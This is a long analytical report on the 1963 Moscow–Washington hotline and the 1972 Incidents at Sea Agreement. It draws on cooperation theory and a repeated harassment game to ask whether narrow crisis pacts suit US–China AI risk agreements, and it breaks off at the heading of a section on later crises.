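# Narrow crisis agreements between hostile states: the Moscow–Washington hotline, the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, and what they suggest for AI risk pacts

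## The two agreements and the question they raise

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the Moscow–Washington hotline in 1963 and signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) in 1972. The hotline is a dedicated, permanently open communication link between the two governments for use in a crisis. INCSEA sets rules for warships and military aircraft that come near each other. Diplomats and naval historians still cite both as agreements that worked, although neither removed any weapons or settled any dispute between the two countries, and the Cold War continued for many years after both.

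The comparison became topical again in September 2026, when the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The headline of ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compared it to the nuclear hotline. Whether the older agreements are a good model depends on what they achieved and what one wanted from them.

### The hotline

In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October President John F. Kennedy wrote to the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, demanding that the Soviet Union dismantle them, and for the next six days the two men bargained while American forces prepared to attack. They had no direct line. A written message could take hours to pass through embassies, translators and code clerks, and some offers came by unusual routes, including one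 that a Soviet agent gave to a television journalist, who took it to the White House. On 26 October Khrushchev proposed a settlement. The next day a second message arrived with a further demand, that the United States remove its own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had to guess which message to answer, and he chose the first. The U.S. State Department's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* concludes that both leaders struggled throughout to understand each other's intentions, despite the many messages and perhaps because of them. If that is right, a faster link could solve only part of the problem.

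The idea of a link was older than the crisis. According to *Hot Line Agreements*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government in April 1962, and the Soviet Union had asked for something similar in July. Both proposals were part of drafts for general and complete disarmament, and the Soviet Union would not separate its version from the rest of its programme. In December, two months after the crisis, the United States suggested that governments could adopt such measures one at a time, which made the hotline possible without waiting for disarmament.

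Charles Stelle and Semyon Tsarapkin, the American and Soviet representatives at the disarmament talks in Geneva, signed the agreement on 20 June 1963. In this short agreement, each government promised to keep its end of the link running and to deliver messages promptly to its leader. The annex in FAS's copy of the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) lists telegraph equipment, so the popular picture of a red telephone is wrong, though the State Department's history repeats it.

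### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

INCSEA addressed a different danger, which arose more between ships' captains and pilots than between leaders. During the 1960s the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that sailed wherever American ships did. At first, the vessels that followed American warships were mostly spy ships disguised as trawlers. They sometimes caused collisions, but they were unarmed, which limited how far a clash could go, according to a book review from Air University, the US Air Force's academic centre. Later in the decade, armed warships were scraping hulls and playing chicken. On 10 May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with a Soviet destroyer in the Sea of Japan. (Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, use the Soviet commander's recollections to show that most accounts name the wrong Soviet ship.) Crews also staged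 mock attacks, in which a ship aimed its guns or missile launchers at the other side's vessel, or an aircraft flew at it as if to bomb it. The targeted ship's captain had very little time to decide whether the attack was real.

The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum's *What Prevented WWIII?* (2018), it accepted after one of its destroyers came off worse in a game of chicken with the British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy, signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Richard Nixon's summit with the Soviet leadership. The agreement requires ships and aircraft to keep a safe distance and forbids mock attacks. The two navies meet once a year to review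 each side's complaints.

### Terms for what such agreements are and what may follow from them

Both agreements are confidence-building measures, meaning steps that make military conduct more predictable without limiting the size or weapons of either force. *Transparency and Confidence-Building*, from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), describes the purpose of such measures as preventing or reducing ambiguity and suspicion. For example, if both navies obey the ban on mock attacks and don't aim their guns at each other for practice, a captain who sees guns turning has much less to guess about, even though each navy has as many guns as before.

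Arms control is a wider term, and its definition has never been quite settled. The best-known definition comes from the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who wrote in 1961 that potential enemies share an interest in avoiding a war neither wants, making the arms competition cheaper and less risky, and limiting the violence if war comes. They counted any military cooperation that serves that interest as arms control. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a security think tank, compared this with some forgotten alternatives in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). One of them, by Robert Bowie, covers only agreements that regulate some aspect of military "capability or potential". The hotline and INCSEA are arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense but arguably not in Bowie's, since they don't regulate capability. "Arms control for AI" is ambiguous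 in the same way, and can mean either a hotline or a limit on what anyone may build.

Two further terms describe what happens to a cooperative arrangement once it exists. Spillover occurs when cooperation on one technical matter creates pressure to cooperate on others, up to political agreement. The term belongs to a theory of how European states came to pool so much of their authority. In the version that the political scientist Philippe Schmitter presents in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002), governments give a joint body a limited task, discover that the task affects many of their other activities, and find it easier to extend the cooperation than to stop. Encapsulation occurs when an arrangement responds to crises with small adjustments and neither grows nor shrinks much. Schmitter regards encapsulation as the normal result of international cooperation and spillover as the exception.

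A modus vivendi is an agreement that each side keeps for its own reasons, not because they share values. *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (Rawls, 1987) gives as the typical case a treaty between two states with conflicting aims. Each state keeps the treaty because breaking it would be against its interests, and each remains ready to gain at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls was writing about citizens of a democracy, and he wanted them to agree on moral grounds instead, so that they would keep supporting the agreement even if their own side became strong enough to do without it.

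Convergence here means judging a pact successful if the parties' politics or values move closer together. It is easily confused with spillover, which concerns how many subjects two governments cooperate on. Two states could sign a dozen agreements and remain as different as they were. The opposite standard, durable narrowness, judges a pact successful if it keeps working on its limited subject through bad relations, with no wider agreement expected.

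Depth, finally, is how far an agreement makes a state act differently from how it would have acted without it. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) proposed this definition in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* If captains were about to stop ramming ships anyway, a rule against ramming is shallow. Nobody can observe what would have happened without an agreement, so any figure for depth is an estimate, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom admit that their measure is crude.

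### Three tests

People who call one of these agreements a success can mean at least three different things, and it helps to ask about them separately.

A pact survives if it stays in force and the parties keep using it. INCSEA has a strong record of survival. In May 1980, five months after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, an American delegation went to Moscow for the annual review as planned. In *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, the naval historian David Winkler (2022) found that the agreement was still in force after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, though nobody was in the mood to celebrate it.

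An agreement stays narrow if its subject does not grow. The two governments modernised the hotline's equipment under agreements of 1971, 1984 and 1988 but kept its purpose the same. In a 1973 protocol to INCSEA, according to FAS, each side also promised not to stage mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships. These are small adjustments of the sort Schmitter calls encapsulation.

The most important test is whether each agreement reduced danger, and it is also the hardest to apply. John Lehman, the US Secretary of the Navy, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum, they fell steeply in the 1970s and rose again in the 1980s, most notably after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. These accounts can both be true, since incidents could have risen in the 1980s and still been less frequent than they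 were twenty years before. Neither account establishes how much of the fall was due to INCSEA. The hotline's effect is even harder to assess, because no one can count the wars it may have prevented.

A pact can pass one of these tests and fail another. In January 1998 the United States and China signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), under which their armed forces hold regular talks on safety at sea and in the air. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, which had to land on the Chinese island of Hainan. The agreement remained in force, although it had not prevented the kind of accident it was meant to make less likely. One collision cannot settle whether the talks made flying safer on average, but it shows that a pact can last without preventing such accidents.

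People disagree about which result counts as a pass on the narrowness test. The other two tests are less contested, since almost anyone would want a pact to last and to lower the risk of war. When the White House (1963) announced the hotline, it called the link a "limited but practical step" and said it hoped that more encompassing measures would follow. Decades later the hotline was still only a hotline, which was something of a disappointment given that hope but counts in its favour if the goal is durable narrowness.

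### The question for AI

In this report, an AI risk pact is an agreement between governments to lower the chance that AI systems cause a disaster, or that an accident with one of them starts a conflict. The current case is the United States and China. At their September 2026 summit, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with the AI incident channel, the link for warnings about serious incidents. (The White House text uses "super intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text uses "AI".) They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended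 without a formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments need a habit of talking before the first emergency.

The two agreements raise the question of what a democratic government should aim for when it signs such a pact with an authoritarian state. It could seek only a channel or a few rules that hold however bad relations become, or it could use the first small agreement to draw the two systems closer. The choice affects the design, because a government that expects the agreement to grow will accept a weak first version that it would reject as a final one. It also affects when to give up, since ten years of cordial but unchanging meetings would be a success under the first aim and stagnation under the second.

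There are four main positions in the argument.

- Narrow pacts lead to wider agreement, because governments that have managed one small danger together acquire reasons, and some trust, to take on larger ones.
- Lasting narrowness is the realistic aim, because rivals will remain rivals and a pact that asks nothing of their politics can go on working when everything else between them has broken down.
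- Narrow pacts last because they demand little, so a long life is weak evidence that a pact changed anyone's behaviour.
- AI needs binding limits on what states and companies build, and neither the hotline nor INCSEA ever contained a limit of that kind.

Some of these views are compatible. One can believe that INCSEA lasted because it was easy to keep and still value it, since an easy rule that prevents a collision is worth having. Downs and colleagues do not object to undemanding treaties, only to using their good record to predict how demanding ones will fare. The hope that narrow agreements will grow does conflict with the case for keeping them narrow, largely over the factual question of whether small agreements between hostile states have tended to widen. The demand for binding limits rests on a judgement about where the danger from AI lies. A communication channel may keep two governments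 from misreading an AI accident, but it does not stop either of them from building the system that causes one.

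## What theories of cooperation predict

The theory that a small agreement between governments can grow into a large one is older than the hotline. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943), and it became known as functionalism. Mitrany distrusted plans for a world federation because they required states to give up sovereignty in one step. He preferred to begin with practical needs that cross borders, such as shipping, aviation and broadcasting, and to create a separate international body for each.

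### From shared tasks to shared government

In Mitrany's account, experts from several countries work through a shared body to solve a problem that none of the countries could solve alone. The people who benefit begin to feel some loyalty to that body, which makes it easier to cooperate on the next problem, and then on others. Eventually, as Schmitter summarises the argument, loyalty to these bodies outweighs loyalty to national governments, and a global political community forms around them. The pressure for further cooperation comes from experts and a satisfied public. Membership of each body depends on its task. Later versions of the theory concentrated on regions (Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009), but one of Mitrany's bodies could in principle include two hostile states.

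Ernst Haas, an American political scientist, kept the same starting point but gave a different explanation of what drives cooperation. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), he studied the European Coal and Steel Community, through which six countries had put those two industries under a joint authority. In his theory, neofunctionalism, the main actors are organised groups and officials who pursue their own interests and don't need to feel any affection for the other countries.

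Some of the pressure to extend cooperation comes from the work itself. A common market in coal and steel runs badly if each member has its own transport policy, so governments that share such a market have a reason to coordinate transport too. Steelmakers, trade unions and political parties then notice that the joint body's decisions affect them and begin to lobby it. If they benefit, they press their own governments for more cooperation. Leon Lindberg, another early neofunctionalist, paid more attention to the thousands of civil servants who met in European committees. He expected them to get into the habit of looking for shared solutions.

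The last of Haas's actors is the joint body's staff, or secretariat. The staff can arrange trades across related subjects, so that each government gives something up and believes it has gained something else. They also have a career interest in a larger mandate. Niemann and Schmitter give the standard names for these pressures: functional spillover comes from the work, political spillover from the interest groups and national officials, and cultivated spillover from the secretariat.

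For a few years, events supported Haas's theory. The coal and steel arrangement led to the European Economic Community and a joint atomic energy body, and the members completed their customs union ahead of schedule. Haas predicted that a European political community would form before the end of the Treaty of Rome's twelve-year transition. Then, in 1965, the French president, Charles de Gaulle, paralysed the Community by boycotting its meetings, and by the mid-1970s Haas had declared the theory obsolete. The theory regained some support in the 1980s, when European integration picked up again.

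The mechanism seems to be real, at least in Europe. In a later example from Niemann and Schmitter, governments that had decided to let people move freely inside the single market depended on one another's border checks, and found that they needed common rules on visas and asylum as well. Rosamond (2005) reports in *The Uniting of Europe and the Foundation of EU Studies* that Joseph Nye, another scholar of integration, concluded in 1971 that Haas and his colleagues had discovered something genuine but peculiar to Europe.

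### What the superpowers lacked

Haas came to a similar view of where the theory applied. Rosamond quotes him listing the conditions under which it could explain the growth of new political communities: industrialised economies, strong interest groups and parties, and leaders who compete for power under constitutional rules. Haas counted the failure of regional integration in Latin America as a success for the theory, because those conditions were missing there.

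Haas's earlier work included another condition, that the members' ideologies should already be converging. At least by his account, this convergence came before the agreements, so Europe does not prove that modest agreements draw political systems together. The west European governments were all democracies when they began cooperating. Cooperation may have made them more alike in other ways, but it did not have to turn a one-party state into a democracy.

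The United States and the Soviet Union were both industrialised, but they met almost none of the other conditions on Haas's list. Neither the hotline nor the Incidents at Sea Agreement had a joint secretariat. The two navies sent delegations to an annual review, but there was no permanent staff with an interest in finding new work. Organised interests were also missing. Soviet citizens could not form independent associations, let alone work with American ones, and no industry in either country earned its income from keeping the two navies' ships apart. The two countries traded little, so few businesses had a reason to want common rules.

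Schmitter, a student of Haas, notes that western Europe had the further advantage of another organisation handling its defence, so its members could argue about steel without also arguing about their survival. The superpowers had no one else to handle their defence, and their agreements were themselves about survival. Schmitter's theory also excludes any process in which members use force to make each other comply. It can still be applied to two nuclear rivals, but only as an extrapolation.

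The work itself created little pressure for wider cooperation, because two navies can stop pointing guns at each other without harmonising anything else. Some pressure did arise within the subject, since the ban on mock attacks against warships did not protect merchant ships until the 1973 protocol covered them too. Niemann's revision of the theory allows for such "pressures from within", which create a need for more cooperation in the same field but no obvious reason to extend it from seamanship to trade or human rights.

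Lindberg's committees are the only part of the European system with a counterpart in INCSEA, whose annual review brought American and Soviet officers together regularly. Whether those meetings could have led to wider cooperation depends on whether Stanley Hoffmann, Haas's best-known critic in the 1960s, was right that technical bargaining stops when it reaches "high politics", the matters on which governments will not negotiate away the national interest. INCSEA is hard to classify in these terms because its rules on signals, distances and manoeuvres are as technical as anything in the coal and steel treaty, but they apply to armed vessels.

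### Schmitter's seven outcomes

Haas's critics complained that he had made spillover sound automatic. Schmitter replaced the single path with a choice that governments face each time an arrangement runs into trouble. He classified their options by scope, the range of subjects the members handle jointly, and level, how much authority they give the joint institution. The United States and the Soviet Union would have widened INCSEA's scope by adding submerged submarines, and raised its level by letting a joint commission decide who was to blame for a collision.

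Seminar slides by Stumpf (2010), in *The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s*, set out the seven strategies of the original version.

| Strategy | Scope | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Spillover | Wider | Higher |
| Spill-around | Wider | About the same |
| Build-up | About the same | Higher |
| Retrench | Narrower | Higher |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Lower |
| Spill-back | Narrower | Lower |
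| Encapsulation | About the same | About the same |

"Muddle-about" first described members who let officials discuss more subjects while taking away the officials' power to decide anything. In his later work, Schmitter uses it for governments that try to carry on without changing their institutions, which is hard to tell apart from encapsulation.

Schmitter thinks encapsulation is the most likely outcome, for reasons that have little to do with hostility. Dissatisfied governments look for the smallest change that meets their common aims and then try to protect it from outside disturbance. The beneficiaries get used to the service they have and don't want to risk it for something larger and less certain. Outsiders come to take the arrangement for granted. Officials who meet regularly may well grow close, but Schmitter expects them to form a small group devoted to keeping its procedures as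 they are, which is nearly the opposite of what Lindberg hoped for from his committees.

Schmitter's model implies that an agreement that does its limited job to both sides' satisfaction is unlikely to spill over into broader cooperation. Members who think they are getting a fair return leave the arrangement alone, and only dissatisfied members reopen it. Mild dissatisfaction tends to push them towards more cooperation, because they want the institution to do better, while strong dissatisfaction pushes them towards leaving.

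Mistrust makes spillover even less likely. Negotiators are cautious at the start of any arrangement because they don't yet know how the others will behave, and Schmitter gives the early rounds a low chance of spillover even among friendly states. In Europe this caution faded as joint rules and institutions became more influential, but INCSEA had no institution that could gain influence like this.

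Schmitter says that hundreds or thousands of international bodies have settled into encapsulation, but he does not say how many began with a chance of doing anything else. By his own count, the European Union, the case the theory was built to explain, had been through as many as five rounds of crisis without settling down. The model is also hard to refute, because some strategy on its list will fit almost any history. Schmitter does name results that would count against it, such as an organisation whose role changes without any prior tension.

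### Enemies who agree on how to fight

Schmitter's model describes the encapsulation of a cooperative arrangement. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1964), in *On self-encapsulating conflicts*, used almost the same word for a conflict in which two rivals accept rules that exclude some ways of fighting and leave others open. The rivals have not settled their dispute and may like each other no better than before. The conflict is self-encapsulating if they arrive at the rules themselves, without a stronger party to impose them, which is the only way open to two superpowers.

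INCSEA fits this description closely. It forbids mock attacks and assumes that each navy will keep following and watching the other. By contrast, a postal union can be encapsulated in Schmitter's sense even though its members have no quarrel.

Etzioni's idea also allows for a modest kind of growth that the debate over spillover tends to obscure. Rivals could ban one dangerous practice after another, at sea, in the air and in space, without moving any closer politically. Schmitter would call this spill-around. These bans could prevent many deaths, even though they would disappoint anyone who hoped for convergence.

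By the 1980s some observers described the whole superpower relationship in this way. Hoffmann (1987), in *Superpower Ethics*, saw a world that combined an old-fashioned balance of power with a revolutionary contest between two blocs. He thought that agreed rules between the superpowers kept order in it while accepting their competition as a fact.

### Is self-interest enough?

Such a pact is a modus vivendi, and Rawls considered its reliance on self-interest a serious weakness. His main example in the 1987 essay on overlapping consensus is Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, they did so because neither could win. Nobody could guarantee that this balance of power would last, and either side would have ended the toleration if it had become dominant.

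In an overlapping consensus, the kind of moral agreement Rawls preferred, each party supports the agreement for reasons drawn from its own beliefs. A Catholic and a Protestant might each conclude, for religious reasons, that forced belief is worthless. They would then keep tolerating each other even if one church came to outnumber the other ten to one. Rawls considers an agreement stable if it would survive a shift that large in the parties' relative strength. By this standard INCSEA was unstable from the start, regardless of how long it lasted.

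The British philosopher John Gray defended modus vivendi in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000). Gray holds that some conflicts between values have no single right answer, so we have no reason to expect reasonable people, or different kinds of government, to agree on one way to live. They need common institutions through which they can coexist, and they can have those without common values. Because nearly every way of life has something to gain from peace, a party to a modus vivendi may have a more lasting interest in it than the temporary advantage that Rawls's example suggests.

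Defenders of modus vivendi can add that moral agreement is not especially secure either. Convictions change, and people who share a principle can fight bitterly over what it requires. When power shifts, the parties to a practical settlement can also renegotiate it instead of abandoning it, as businesses do with contracts. Rawls's answer is that if a settlement must be renegotiated whenever one side grows stronger, it gives the weaker side less protection as its need for protection grows.

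Rawls thought that people who first accept a modus vivendi as a truce may come to trust each other and value the arrangement for its own sake, after years of seeing the other side keep its word. This is the closest his essay comes to the hope that narrow pacts will grow. But his citizens live under the same constitution, deal with each other every day, and have courts to settle their disputes. Naval delegations that meet once a year have far less basis for trust.

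### A harassment game

Rawls and Gray disagree about how much strain an agreement based on self-interest can withstand. A simple game makes that question more precise. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates of anything about the real navies.

Suppose two navies meet every month and each decides whether to harass the other's ships. A navy that harasses gains 2, perhaps because it learns how its rival reacts, and the rival loses 3. Each navy's harassment also adds an expected accident loss of r for both sides, because a collision damages two ships. The table shows the net result for one navy.

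| | Rival holds back | Rival harasses |
|---|---|---|
| Navy holds back | 0 | −3 − r |
| Navy harasses | 2 − r | −1 − 2r |

When r is 1, each navy gets 0 if both show restraint and −3 if both harass. If only one harasses, it gets +1 and its victim gets −4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In a single meeting, each navy does better by harassing whatever the other does, so both end up with −3 although both would prefer 0.

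Repeated meetings change the calculation. Let each navy hold back until the other harasses it, and then harass in every month that follows. Let the discount factor, δ, be the weight that a navy gives to next month's result compared with this month's, so that at 1 the two count equally and at 0 next month doesn't matter. A navy that breaks the truce gains 2 − r once and loses 1 + 2r in each later month. In today's terms those losses add up to (1 + 2r) × δ/(1 − δ). Breaking the truce does not pay as long as

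δ ≥ (2 − r)/(3 + r).

The discount factor has to be at least 0.5625 when r is 0.2, but only 0.25 when r is 1, which even a very impatient navy could manage. Danger encourages restraint by reducing what a navy gains from breaking the truce and by making the feud that follows more harmful. If r is above 2, harassment hurts the harasser more than it helps, and a sensible navy holds back without any threat of retaliation. A treaty against harassment would then be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense.

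If a bad encounter with a British aircraft carrier helped persuade the Soviet navy to negotiate, one reading in the game's terms is that the encounter raised the navy's estimate of r.

The conditions for restraint change if only one navy can harass the other. The weaker navy cannot retaliate, so patience makes no difference, and restraint requires r to be at least 2. The American navy had something like this advantage on the open ocean while the Soviet navy stayed near its own coast. The growth of the Soviet fleet in the 1960s made encounters more dangerous, but by this reasoning it also gave the United States a motive to accept rules.

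A truce can also survive a short crisis. With r at 1 and δ at 0.5, a navy would still hold back if harassing were briefly worth anything up to 4 instead of the usual 2, because the future losses would outweigh the gain. That would change if the crisis made the navy stop caring about the future.

Under permanent retaliation, one misunderstanding ends the truce for good. If there is a 5% chance each month that one navy mistakes an innocent manoeuvre for harassment, the truce will last 20 months on average. The navies could instead agree to a milder punishment, such as one month of mutual harassment after each breach, followed by a return to restraint. With r at 1, that is enough to deter breaches if δ is at least 1/3. With r at 0.2, one month is not enough however patient the navies are, and two months are enough only if δ is at least about 0.74. So when navies worry less about accidents, punishments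 have to last longer, and misunderstandings do more damage. A yearly meeting at which officers can explain what happened is therefore valuable even if they don't trust each other.

The payoffs in the game don't include goodwill. Each navy would harass the other if it could get away with it, yet both hold back, so restraint does not require goodwill. Only historical evidence can show whether American and Soviet officers felt any, and whether it helped.

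The model also leaves out most of what makes real retaliation hard to control. It treats each navy as a single decision-maker, but captains and pilots made many of the decisions. They may retaliate out of pride or habit, and Bartos and Wehr note in *Escalation and Deescalation* that the urge to retaliate is stronger where a culture approves of it. The model also assumes the same r for both sides. A government that believes its rival fears collisions more than it does may find the danger useful, which is how some analysts explain China's attitude to encounters at sea.

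The payoffs also don't explain how a truce begins. With r at 1, mutual harassment is as self-sustaining as mutual restraint, because a navy that stops on its own goes from −3 to −4. The two navies have to stop together and agree on what counts as stopping. A written agreement can achieve both without changing what either side wants.

### What to look for in INCSEA's history

Mitrany's functionalism predicts that INCSEA should have widened, because officers who had solved one problem together would have moved on to others and the public would have come to value the results. Haas's neofunctionalism would predict the same without the conditions he later added, but almost none of those conditions held between the superpowers, so the full theory predicts no spillover. INCSEA's narrowness is therefore weak evidence against neofunctionalism, though it does count against expecting the European pattern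 from two hostile states with no joint institution and little trade.

If Schmitter is right, the two sides should have responded to problems with small adjustments to the agreement, and any larger change should have followed a period when one side thought it was benefiting too little. Etzioni's idea implies, more specifically, that the forbidden practices should have become rarer while the permitted ones, such as shadowing and eavesdropping, continued or increased. If every kind of confrontation at sea declined together, a general improvement in relations would better explain the decline.

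The theories disagree most clearly about what happens when one side becomes much weaker. Rawls expects a modus vivendi to fail then. The Russian navy shrank drastically after the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, yet INCSEA remained in force. This seems to support Gray, although an agreement can also stay in force when the stronger side has merely lost interest in harassing anyone. Another possibility comes from the game, where restraint depends on whether each side can still punish the other for harassment. A much smaller navy may be able to do that with some aircraft and a few determined captains.

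## The documentary record of the hotline

Leaders rarely let the public read what they write to each other in a crisis, so most claims about the hotline's value are hard to check. The main exception is June 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, used the link throughout the six-day war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The United States has since released their messages, along with operators' notes of when most of the messages were sent and received. The records from later crises are less complete, but they show that leaders also used the hotline to threaten and contradict each other.

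### Teleprinters in two alphabets

In 1958, Schelling, the arms control strategist, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, suggested to American officials that they set up a direct line to Moscow. The State Department at first had a telephone in mind. According to *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017), the two governments chose written messages because a leader on the telephone might lose his temper, decide too quickly or suffer from a bad translation.

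The annex in Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (1963) describes the equipment. Moscow wrote in Russian and Washington in English, so Moscow gave Washington four sets of Cyrillic teleprinters and received four sets in the Latin alphabet. The receiving side translated the messages, so neither government had to trust the other's translation. The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried messages between the operators and served as a backup.

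The two governments sent their messages in code, using machines that the Soviet Union bought from the United States. Each government made the key tapes for its outgoing messages and handed them to the other's embassy, so neither had to reveal its own codes. The Soviet Union paid for the cable from Moscow to Helsinki, the United States paid for the cable from Washington to London, and they split the cost of the stretch between Helsinki and London.

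According to Electrospaces' *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), the hotline has never been a telephone line. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, often passages from literature. Leaders used the link only for New Year's greetings until June 1967, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, and Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had the line extended to the White House when he learned this.

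The memorandum reserves the link for "time of emergency" without defining the term. An American working paper of December 1962 had been more specific, describing a military crisis that seemed to threaten one of the two countries directly and was moving too fast for normal diplomacy. Few of the known messages clearly meet that description.

### Six days in June 1967

The crisis had been building since mid-May, but neither leader used the hotline until the fighting began. Israel attacked Egypt on the morning of 5 June. Kosygin's first message reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., and the State Department's *Editorial Note* calls it the first substantive one since the link opened on 30 August 1963. By 10 June the two governments had exchanged 20 messages, and the Soviet side had begun every exchange but one.

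Nobody had much practice. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, was in Washington and helped to handle the messages. He later recalled that the American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address the premier and had been told "Comrade Kosygin". Johnson's first reply went out that way, and the Russians wondered whether he was making fun of them. (The American file copy is addressed to "Chairman Kosygin".)

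The table gives Washington times for five of Kosygin's messages, taken from the operators' notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967* and the documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*.

| Message from Kosygin | Left Moscow | Reached Washington | Reached Johnson | Official translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 June, accepts cease-fire | 6:07 p.m. | 6:10 | 6:15 | 6:38 |
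| 7 June, Soviet position | 8:18 a.m. | 8:23 | 8:34 | 9:20 |
| 8 June, demands withdrawal | 9:48 a.m. | 10:15 | 10:31 | 12:35 p.m. |
| 8 June, answers on the *Liberty* | 12:20 p.m. | 12:23 | 12:30 | 1:15 |
| 10 June, threatens action | 8:48 a.m. | 8:52 | 9:05 | no time given |

These were very fast compared with the hours messages had taken in 1962. But the president first saw a hurried translation, and the official one could arrive more than two hours later.

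The hotline's speed was of limited use when Kosygin could not instruct his own diplomats in time. On 6 June Johnson proposed a United Nations resolution calling for a cease-fire and a withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply, and in the meantime the Soviet ambassador at the UN accepted a simple cease-fire with no withdrawal. Thompson thought the United States would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal, which the Soviet Union's Arab allies would have much preferred.

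The hotline did help remove one misunderstanding that day. Egypt was claiming that American aircraft had joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet newspapers repeated the charge. American diplomats had already complained through normal channels, with little effect. Johnson then used the hotline to remind Kosygin that Moscow knew where the American aircraft carriers were, because Soviet ships were following them. Simon and Simon found that Moscow then asked those ships whether American planes had taken part. The answer was no, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. But Kosygin never told Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials went on arguing against a charge that Moscow had already dropped.

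### The attack on the *Liberty*

The best-known exchange concerns the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship that Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked off the Egyptian coast on 8 June. The American fleet did not know at first who was responsible, and it ordered two carriers to send armed aircraft to defend the ship. American warplanes flying towards Egypt would have looked like proof to anyone in Moscow or Cairo who half believed the Egyptian story.

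Johnson's message left at 11:17 a.m. and reached Moscow seven minutes later. He wrote that Israel had apparently torpedoed the ship by mistake and that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Kosygin replied at 12:20 that he had passed the information to the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, which was useful because Egypt had broken off relations with the United States. Kosygin also mistook the ship's name for a type of vessel, calling it a "Liberty Type Ship".

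Thompson considered this a textbook use of the hotline, and he said it made a big impression on the Russians. It is the clearest case in the record of a message that corrected a dangerous impression before anyone acted on it. The details are a little less tidy. An American official had telephoned the Soviet embassy with much the same explanation an hour earlier, so the hotline was not the only warning. The pilots' original orders allowed them to destroy the attackers if necessary, which goes well beyond investigating. And the fleet had apparently ordered the aircraft back at about 10:40, more than half an hour before Johnson's message left. The president could reach Moscow in minutes, but his news of his own navy was out of date. (The *Liberty* itself was so close to the fighting partly because orders to stay 100 miles from the coast had never reached it.)

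### Kosygin's threat

Two days later, with Israel advancing into Syria, Kosygin used the same link to warn that if Israel did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones. Thompson checked the Russian text to confirm that it included the word "military". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered the president's advisers speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting.

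Johnson's reply by teleprinter was calm and contained no threat. He signalled firmness separately by approving McNamara's suggestion to turn the American fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the move to Moscow at once.

The two leaders then disagreed about whether the firing had stopped. Johnson passed on an Israeli assurance that it had. Kosygin replied that he was in constant touch with Damascus and that the offensive was continuing. The United States had no embassy in Syria, and most of the people in the room suspected that Kosygin was right. A senior American official told the Israeli ambassador that the assurance had better be true, or American credibility with the Russians would suffer. The most useful information came from a televised meeting of the UN Security Council, where Israel accepted whatever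 cease-fire arrangements the UN observers proposed. The leaders exchanged six messages in little more than three hours, and by noon the fighting was ending.

Simon and Simon mostly credit the Americans' level-headed response for the outcome. They also report that Moscow had told a KGB officer to find out informally how the United States would react if Soviet forces intervened, but that his lunch with an American official took place after the crisis had passed. If the morning's messages had gone badly, Soviet leaders would have made decisions without the information they had asked for.

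### Later crises

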